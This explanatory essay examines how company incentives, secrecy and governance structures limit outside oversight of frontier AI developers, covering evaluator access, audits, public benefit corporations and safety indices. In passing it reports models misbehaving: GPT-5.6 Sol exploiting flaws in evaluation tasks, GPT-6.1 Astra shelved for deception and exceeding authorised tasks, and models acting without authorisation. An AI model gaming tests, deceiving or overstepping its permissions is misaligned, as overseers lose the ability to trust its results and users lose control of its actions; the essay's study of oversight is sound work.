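# How company incentives and secrecy limit outside oversight of AI development

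## What outside overseers need to know and who holds it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest current level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the best. Companies build most of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China.

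A company that trains a frontier model learns a lot about it that nobody else knows, such as what went into the training data, how the model scored on unpublished tests, and whether any staff objected to its release. External oversight means that people the company does not employ check the model and the company's conduct. Some of them work for evaluators, which are outside groups that test models or assess risks, usually by agreement with the developer. METR and Apollo Research are non-profit evaluators with broad interests, while SecureBio concentrates on biological risks and Irregular on cyberattacks. METR is funded by donations, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, but they also test by agreement with developers. Regulators enforce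 the laws that apply, courts get information through lawsuits, and journalists get it from sources.

### Three audiences

A company can inform one group of outsiders fully and tell the others nothing. A contracted evaluator or auditor sees confidential material because it has promised not to reveal it, usually in a contract called a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). A regulator may be able to demand information and punish a refusal, but only as far as its statute allows. The public, which here includes customers, investors, insurers and independent researchers, has only what the company publishes and what people can learn by using the product.

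Companies regard much of the information they withhold as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because outsiders generally do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) include a nondisclosure clause under which the outside party's duty of confidentiality ends after two years for ordinary information, but lasts for a trade secret as long as it remains one.

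When a document has several audiences, companies redact it, removing information before they publish it or hand it over. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted text when it reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator who has read the full text can at least tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

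Brundage and colleagues think publication alone can never provide adequate oversight, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. For instance, a full account of how a model's safeguards against weapons misuse might fail would help anyone trying to defeat them. This seems right, but it makes oversight depend heavily on the evaluator. If the evaluator has to sign an NDA that forbids it from reporting a bad result, the public is no better off.

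### The evidence and its holders

The table lists the main kinds of evidence that overseers may need. "By default" means that no special agreement is in place and no law compels disclosure. In that case, a regulator sees roughly what the public sees.

| Evidence | What it could help settle | Who can see it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model) | Whether the model on sale is the model the company tested; what internal analysis of it reveals | The developer alone, unless it releases the weights |
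| Training data and methods | Whether training taught hazardous skills or rewarded concealment | The developer; the public gets summaries at most |
| Raw chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) | Whether the reasoning mentions being under test, or deliberate underperformance | The developer, which often keeps it from users |
| Test results | Whether the published scores are typical or hand-picked | The developer in full; the public in selection |
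| Internal deployment (the company's use of a model in its own work) | Which models staff rely on before release, and with what permissions | The developer |
| Incident logs | How often models or safeguards have failed in practice | The developer, apart from what users notice and report |
| Security records | Whether an intruder or an employee could steal the weights | The developer |
| Board and release decisions | Whether the company followed its own policy | Directors, executives and the staff involved |
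| Staff testimony | How written procedures work on an ordinary day | The staff, who may have signed agreements not to talk |

Developers have been sharing less of this information with the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much developers disclose, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque subjects. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But Stanford HAI reports a similar trend, with developers no longer disclosing the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

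Releasing a model's weights does not by itself make its developer transparent. Anyone can run an open-weight model without knowing what data its developer trained it on. In the results on the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers with open weights outscored the eight without as a group, but three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, scored in the bottom half.

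Contracted evaluators see more, but the developer decides how much. OpenAI says that by default it gives them models and information that it intends to make public or that are ready for production, with deeper access where the tests require it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training and deployment. In the most in-depth pilots they knew of, the only evidence from staff was one interview.

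Practice has since changed on some of these points. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI in their own work. It was sensible to ask about internal use because developers generally use a new model inside the company for weeks or months before any release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which Anthropic had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An outsider who tested only public products would not have known during those weeks that the model existed.

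### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Overseers can have different degrees of access to the model itself. Black-box access means sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, typically through an API, an interface that lets one program query another. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or some of its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it computes). White-box access lets overseers inspect the weights, the architecture and all the activations. Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers material around the model: source code, training data, documentation, logs and the organisation's records.

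*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) matches each level of access to the people who typically investigate an AI failure. The model's owner has white-box access. A business that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, which here means its own prompts, logs and records of what the system did. A regulator who arrives after the incident has black-box access and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get more.

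Authors draw the boundaries between access levels differently. Brundage and colleagues count the chain of thought as grey-box material, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows that a black-box evaluator may sometimes see it. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that testers had "grey-box access" unless it lists what that access included.

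With black-box access, an evaluator can find a dangerous ability by getting the model to display it. Showing that an ability is absent is much harder. Deeper access helps by lowering the chance of a false negative, in which a model has a dangerous capability that nobody detects. But deeper access can also reveal information that competitors would like to have. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can use a model's output probabilities to work out details of its size and architecture. They think companies can limit this risk with controlled interfaces, contracts and on-site document rooms like those in other industries.

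Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to a model from information about it and time to test it. Testing windows range from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who has a model's weights for four days may well learn less than one who has API access for two months.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

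The glossary of OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as a particular test or measurement. An assessment is a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim, and may draw on documents and interviews as well as tests. An audit is more demanding still. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

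On this view, an audit should assess the company as a whole. A test result can be correct about one model and still mislead people about the developer's risks, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer runs many models at once, and testers may examine a well-behaved flagship model but not an internal tool with far wider permissions. The tested model may also become riskier the following week, when engineers connect it to a new tool or relax a filter. Or the public product may be well protected while the servers that store the weights are not, so a thief could steal the weights and run the model with no protections at all.

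When METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release, and some people took it for an auditor. In a 2024 post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR replied that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. The work was all under NDA, and METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would inform the decision to release the models.

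METR, then part of ARC, also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged this in its system card for GPT-4, the document in which a developer describes a model's properties and risks. The evaluators could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), and they never had the released version, which had a longer context and was better at solving problems. A customer who read that outside experts had tested GPT-4 might reasonably have assumed that they had tested the released version.

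Two years later, METR had better access, including to raw chains of thought, for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026. METR (2026) said that both sides understood OpenAI's review of the text as a check for confidential material, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR still told readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

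### Checking a claim that a model is below a danger threshold

Suppose a developer has published a safety framework, which is a policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. The developer then announces that its new model is below the threshold for automating AI research. How much of that claim can each outsider check?

A user has the framework, the system card and the released product. The user can check whether the documents agree with each other and whether the stated threshold is specific enough to test. The user can also give the model hard research tasks. If the model does something the developer said it could not do, that is evidence against the developer's claim. The user learns little if the model fails, because the product's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do and usage limits can prevent the user from running enough tasks.

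An evaluator with API access and a cooperative developer can do much better. It may get a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, and it can run its own private tests many times. The scores still need careful interpretation because they depend on the tools and budget the evaluator gives the model. OpenAI cites an AISI test of cyberattack skills in which a budget that let the model read and write ten times as much text raised performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

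METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how wide the uncertainty can be. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited flaws in the tests instead of doing the tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of its figures a robust measurement. It still judged the model to be below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

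Evaluators cannot learn some of the facts that bear on such a claim through an API. When METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it published a table of assurances from OpenAI that it said it had assumed to be true and had not independently verified. OpenAI had assured METR, among other things, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the company was not relying on the model for critical safety work. METR deserves credit for publishing the list, which covers much of what anyone worried about a deceptive model would want to know.

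An auditor with internal records could test most of those assurances. Training logs would help show whether the developer had penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. Records of computing use might reveal an undisclosed, stronger model. The auditor could repeat a sample of the company's own tests to check whether it had published only the favourable results. The auditor could also compare the tested model with the one customers use, and ask staff whether the release followed the written policy. Auditors who work from samples still have to assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

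METR was partly in this position when it examined Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. Anthropic gave it additional non-public materials. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. That finding is about the argument and could be correct even if the model were harmless. A careful reader of the public report might have suspected the same, but METR could check that suspicion against the non-public materials.

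## How money and ownership affect safety decisions

A company that delays a model to make it safer pays for the delay, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and they use the idea to explain why factories pollute more than their neighbours would like. The same reasoning applies to frontier AI because a model that fails badly could hurt people who never used it.

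### A hypothetical delay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company could delay a release for more safety work at a cost of $0.5 billion. The work would cut the chance of an accident that does $200 billion of harm from 3% to 2%. This would reduce the expected harm to society by 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, which is four times what the delay would cost the company.

Now suppose the company would bear only 10% of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. Its expected gain from waiting is 0.10 × 0.01 × $200 billion, or $0.2 billion. That is less than the $0.5 billion cost of waiting, so a company that cares only about profit releases the model. It would wait only if it bore more than 25% of the harm, because 25% of the $2 billion expected reduction in harm is $0.5 billion.

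*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, $0.5 billion is less than three days of revenue and about 25 days of adjusted operating profit.

The company's loss from a delay can be larger or smaller than society's. If customers buy from a rival during the delay, most of the money the company loses goes to the rival. If they go without something useful, society may lose more than the company does. Because of limited liability, a company with $40 billion in assets can pay for at most 20% of a $200 billion harm, so it would release the model even under a law that made it liable for all of the harm. If a rival close behind raised the cost of waiting to $1 billion, the company would wait only if it had to bear more than half the harm.

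The least certain number in the example is the one percentage point reduction in risk, which nobody can measure well. If the extra work lowered the risk by only a tenth as much, it would save society $0.2 billion and would not be worth doing. The people best placed to estimate the reduction work for the company, and many of them own shares in it. An outsider who sees a quick release but not the tests behind it cannot tell whether the company ignored the risk or had good reason to think it was small.

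Companies also have a financial reason not to disclose bad test results. Publishing one helps customers, regulators and other developers' safety teams, but only the company loses sales and gives evidence to people who might sue it.

### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to change this calculation by changing who controls the company and what its directors may consider. Both are public benefit corporations. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic explains that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

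Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other factors, and in the hypothetical above they could count the whole $2 billion.

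Directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic do not have to give the public benefit any particular weight. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. Delaware law lets only stockholders sue over how directors weigh the public benefit, so a member of the public whom a model has harmed cannot sue on those grounds. There is little precedent for a company of Anthropic's size, since the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller.

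### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later put its commercial work into a subsidiary that the nonprofit's directors controlled. In November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors gave in and reinstated him, and the board members most concerned about safety lost their seats.

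Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, discusses a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on "mission guardians", people whom a company empowers to override its investors for the sake of a mission. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had ever had them: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep independent directors who could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli licensee, but Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights.

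Fried argues that the guardians at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if its board had never acted. The 2023 episode at OpenAI still shows that the legal power to dismiss an executive gives a board little control if the staff will leave with the executive.

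OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. On paper, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the public benefit corporation, and that board can dismiss Altman. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also veto safety-related decisions. Fried thinks the new arrangement constrains the directors no more than the old one did. According to Gioino, Altman selected the current board and nearly every Foundation director also sits on it, so Foundation directors who overruled the board would mostly be overruling themselves. Fried is less worried about OpenAI removing the word "safely" from its mission statement, because state attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety and security.

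No court has ruled on the merits of the reorganisation. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued to undo it and to remove Altman. A judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after the jury found that Musk had sued too late (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company who hold a special class of its stock. The stock lets them elect and remove some of the directors, and the number they can elect has risen in stages. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that directors the Trust appointed became a majority of the board only in April 2026.

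Critics have long asked whether the Trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the terms for doing so. Fried confirmed in June 2026 that a large enough majority of investors could end the Trust and remove its directors, but considered this a strength, arguing that trustees who can lose their positions will not go too far. It looks more like a weakness for anyone relying on the Trust to protect the public, because investors would be most likely to use this power when safety became expensive.

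Anthropic's stock market listing has since shifted power towards the founders. They own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and on the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new stock cannot dilute this share, and that it lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in that company for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's vote splits in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Amazon and Google, both large investors, hold shares in a class with almost no voting rights.

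Public shareholders therefore cannot vote to make Anthropic release a model sooner. It is less clear that the Trust could make Anthropic delay a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management and act mainly through the directors they pick. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Anthropic's employees have their own class of shares, with votes on certain matters, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 to get their way.

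Founders and employees also gain when the share price rises. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing-day valuation. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with around $4 billion.

The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees have chosen directors, but Fried said in June that the arrangement had not yet been through a real conflict.

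### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

The other three developers have no comparable structure. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation. Alphabet's management can replace the head of the division, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry extra votes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more independence through a separate legal structure and that Google had turned them down.

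At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive and controls a majority of the votes, so nobody can dismiss him. Meta has an Oversight Board, but it reviews content decisions on the company's social networks, and Olson (2026) calls it "largely toothless" in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*.

Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024. It is now part of SpaceX, the rocket company Musk controls, under the name SpaceXAI. A public benefit designation gives outsiders little assurance if the owners can drop it at will.

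### Share listings

Four of these five developers are now part of publicly traded companies. Google listed in 2004 and Meta in 2012. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic began trading on 19 November at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

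OpenAI is still private. It filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026 but set no date, saying that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Both explanations may be true. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in June, so waiting on safety grounds also gave it time to reach $1 trillion.

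Going public forces a company to disclose a good deal. Anthropic's S-1 described its voting arrangements in far more detail than before and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But securities law exists to protect investors. In the hypothetical, they would want to know about the $20 billion of harm the company might bear, and much less about the other $180 billion. Mowshowitz complains that the S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

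The financial pressure is also large. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. A company with obligations of that size needs its revenue to keep growing, which makes any delay harder to accept.

### Decisions to wait and decisions to go ahead

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promises to pause in certain circumstances regardless of what its competitors did. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the S-1, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it on its own initiative, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. One reasonable argument for this is that if a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway, one company's delay prevents much less harm and hurts the company at least as much. But every developer can make the same argument, and then none of them stops.

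In September 2026, after a series of hacking incidents, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all endorsed a possible joint pause. Olson reports that stock markets around the world dipped the following Monday. Many people doubted the companies' motives. The investor Gavin Baker thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was sincere, but that his proposals would help Anthropic's business in the long run. David Sacks, a White House adviser, had argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. If Sacks is right, the leaders would lose little by supporting a joint pause, so their support is weak evidence that they would give up money for safety.

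That same month, OpenAI made a more costly choice by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks its users had authorised.

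This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a delay, but weaker evidence that it will do so for the sake of outsiders, since customers do not want to buy a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. In terms of the hypothetical, OpenAI would have borne much more than 10% of that harm. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was also fairly short. Jain attributed the decision to company standards, so it does not show how the Foundation's committee would use its veto.

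On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, signers of a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, called it "not a safe AI company". They accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned pause commitments. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

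Anthropic's own filing supports part of the accusation. Mowshowitz describes self-improving AI as the core of the business plan in the S-1. Anthropic also addressed the substance of the accusation in the filing, three weeks before the statement. It expects to lose to its rivals if it does not build such systems, and believes that slowing down will work only if the whole industry does it. The signers and the company therefore agree on much of what Anthropic is doing but disagree about whether competition excuses it. The race and the dropped commitments give outsiders less reason to expect that Anthropic would stop alone if a future model were more dangerous than anyone else's, but they do not show that its current models are.

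### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders can judge such decisions only from what companies disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic attempt to measure that disclosure. Its research team scores each company on its flagship model, covering subjects such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. For the December 2025 edition, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, and the research team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

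Companies' average transparency score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Some companies' scores fell by a lot, even allowing for the changed indicators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

Companies' scores also vary widely around the average. Stanford University (2025) describes top, middle and bottom groups scoring around 75, 35 and 15 respectively, with IBM scoring highest. If the whole industry faced strong pressure to disclose, the scores would probably be closer together. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it rather than on incentives common to the industry.

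The index measures disclosure and not safety. A company could score well by describing careless practices in full.

### Whether customers, insurers and courts reward safety

Customers avoid unsafe products, insurers charge more for risky ones, and courts award damages. Each of these increases the share of the harm that a developer bears. Some people argue that together they already give developers enough reason to be careful, but that is much less certain.

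The index offers some evidence that customers may push companies to disclose more. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses are considerably more transparent than the other nine, and scored around five times as many points on how their models are built. Business customers may be demanding this information. But a company that is not competing at the frontier may also have fewer valuable secrets to protect, and the index cannot separate the two explanations.

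Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have become much more careful about dangerous questions. She wonders whether that will last as the companies face more competition from Chinese open models that are likely to answer anything. Some US businesses already use Chinese models to save money, according to Olson. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 mostly to users disliking several of its models and being impressed by OpenAI's. Customers seem to react quickly to quality they can see for themselves, but they have no direct way to observe a one-point change in the chance of a catastrophe.

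Lawsuits put more pressure on companies when the victim is identifiable. Gioino reports that OpenAI faces several wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence, which gives the company a financial reason to improve how the product treats vulnerable users. Liability deters rare and very large harms less effectively, because victims may be unable to prove which model caused the harm and the damages may exceed what the company owns.

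Insurance could help with the second problem if premiums depended on how safe a developer was. An insurer would need test results and incident records to set such premiums, but developers keep these private. Coverage has also been small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, and one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.15% of the $200 billion harm in the hypothetical.

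## Safety culture and security practice inside the companies

Employees, rather than directors or shareholders, usually decide whether to stop a test or follow up an alarm. The shared habits that shape their decisions are commonly called safety culture. The term spread after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it in their report on the causes.

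Attitudes are hard to check, so it helps to define safety culture by practices an outsider could observe. A developer has a strong safety culture if someone outside the product team can stop a release, bad news reaches that person quickly, safety work gets a substantial share of staff time and computing power, and staff study incidents and fix their causes.

### How other industries measure it

US nuclear inspectors check how a plant deals with the problems its workers report, and whether the workers feel free to report them. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report mistakes, including their own. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not use these reports to punish people, because pilots who expected punishment would stop reporting.

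After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker surveyed and interviewed workers at BP's five US refineries. The panel found that BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refineries were safe. But that rate mostly reflects accidents such as falls and is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. A low count of past accidents could mislead an AI developer in the same way.

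The evidence about frontier AI developers is much thinner. Most of it comes from the companies, former employees, or researchers who score public documents. Companies describe their better practices, people who resign may be unusually dissatisfied, and public documents set out rules without showing whether staff follow them under pressure.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The commitment was unusually specific, and outsiders could have checked it if OpenAI had published the figures.

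The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to receiving 20%.

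The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and its supply then tripled every year, the team's 20 units would have been less than 7% of the supply after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI also didn't specify how much the team should get in any given year, so it could have provided very little at first without clearly breaking the promise.

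Outsiders still cannot tell how much developers spend on safety. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers, and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+".

### Staff letters

Open letters are some evidence of whether employees will raise concerns in public. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism". The Hill reported that some of them feared retaliation.

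Employees of several competing developers published a much larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

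In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the public list of signers on the first day. The list had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google and Meta have many times more employees than Anthropic, so the gap between them and Anthropic is much wider as a share of employees than in these counts.

An employee took little risk by signing a letter that the chief executive had also signed, so the letter is weaker evidence that companies tolerate dissent than one criticising the signers' own employers would be. Even so, 267 signers, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous, perhaps because they feared consequences at work or wanted privacy.

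The letter is better evidence of what people with inside knowledge believe. Its signers agree that competition makes it hard for a company to slow down when it should, though The Decoder points out that they disagree on much else. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in a later essay, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

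Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than 1,300 people had signed the letter. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, partly in response, had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. But both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares safety practices at nine companies. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas to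 get an overall score, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

The table shows the overall results and the three areas closest to safety culture. "Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future systems.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
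| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI missed a C+, its grade in the previous edition, by 0.02 points.

The experts' comments on who can stop a release are more useful than the grades. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of internal safety leaders. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions, and xAI's does not specify who makes them. Executives at these companies may well be cautious, but no rule would stop them from going ahead with a release, so outsiders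 have to trust their judgment.

The experts also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

Critics question the index's neutrality. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. These views may well have made the grades harsher, but they probably affected the companies' ranking less. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still take the top three places if the existential safety grades were excluded.

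Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable objection to some of the safeguard grades, but it does not explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

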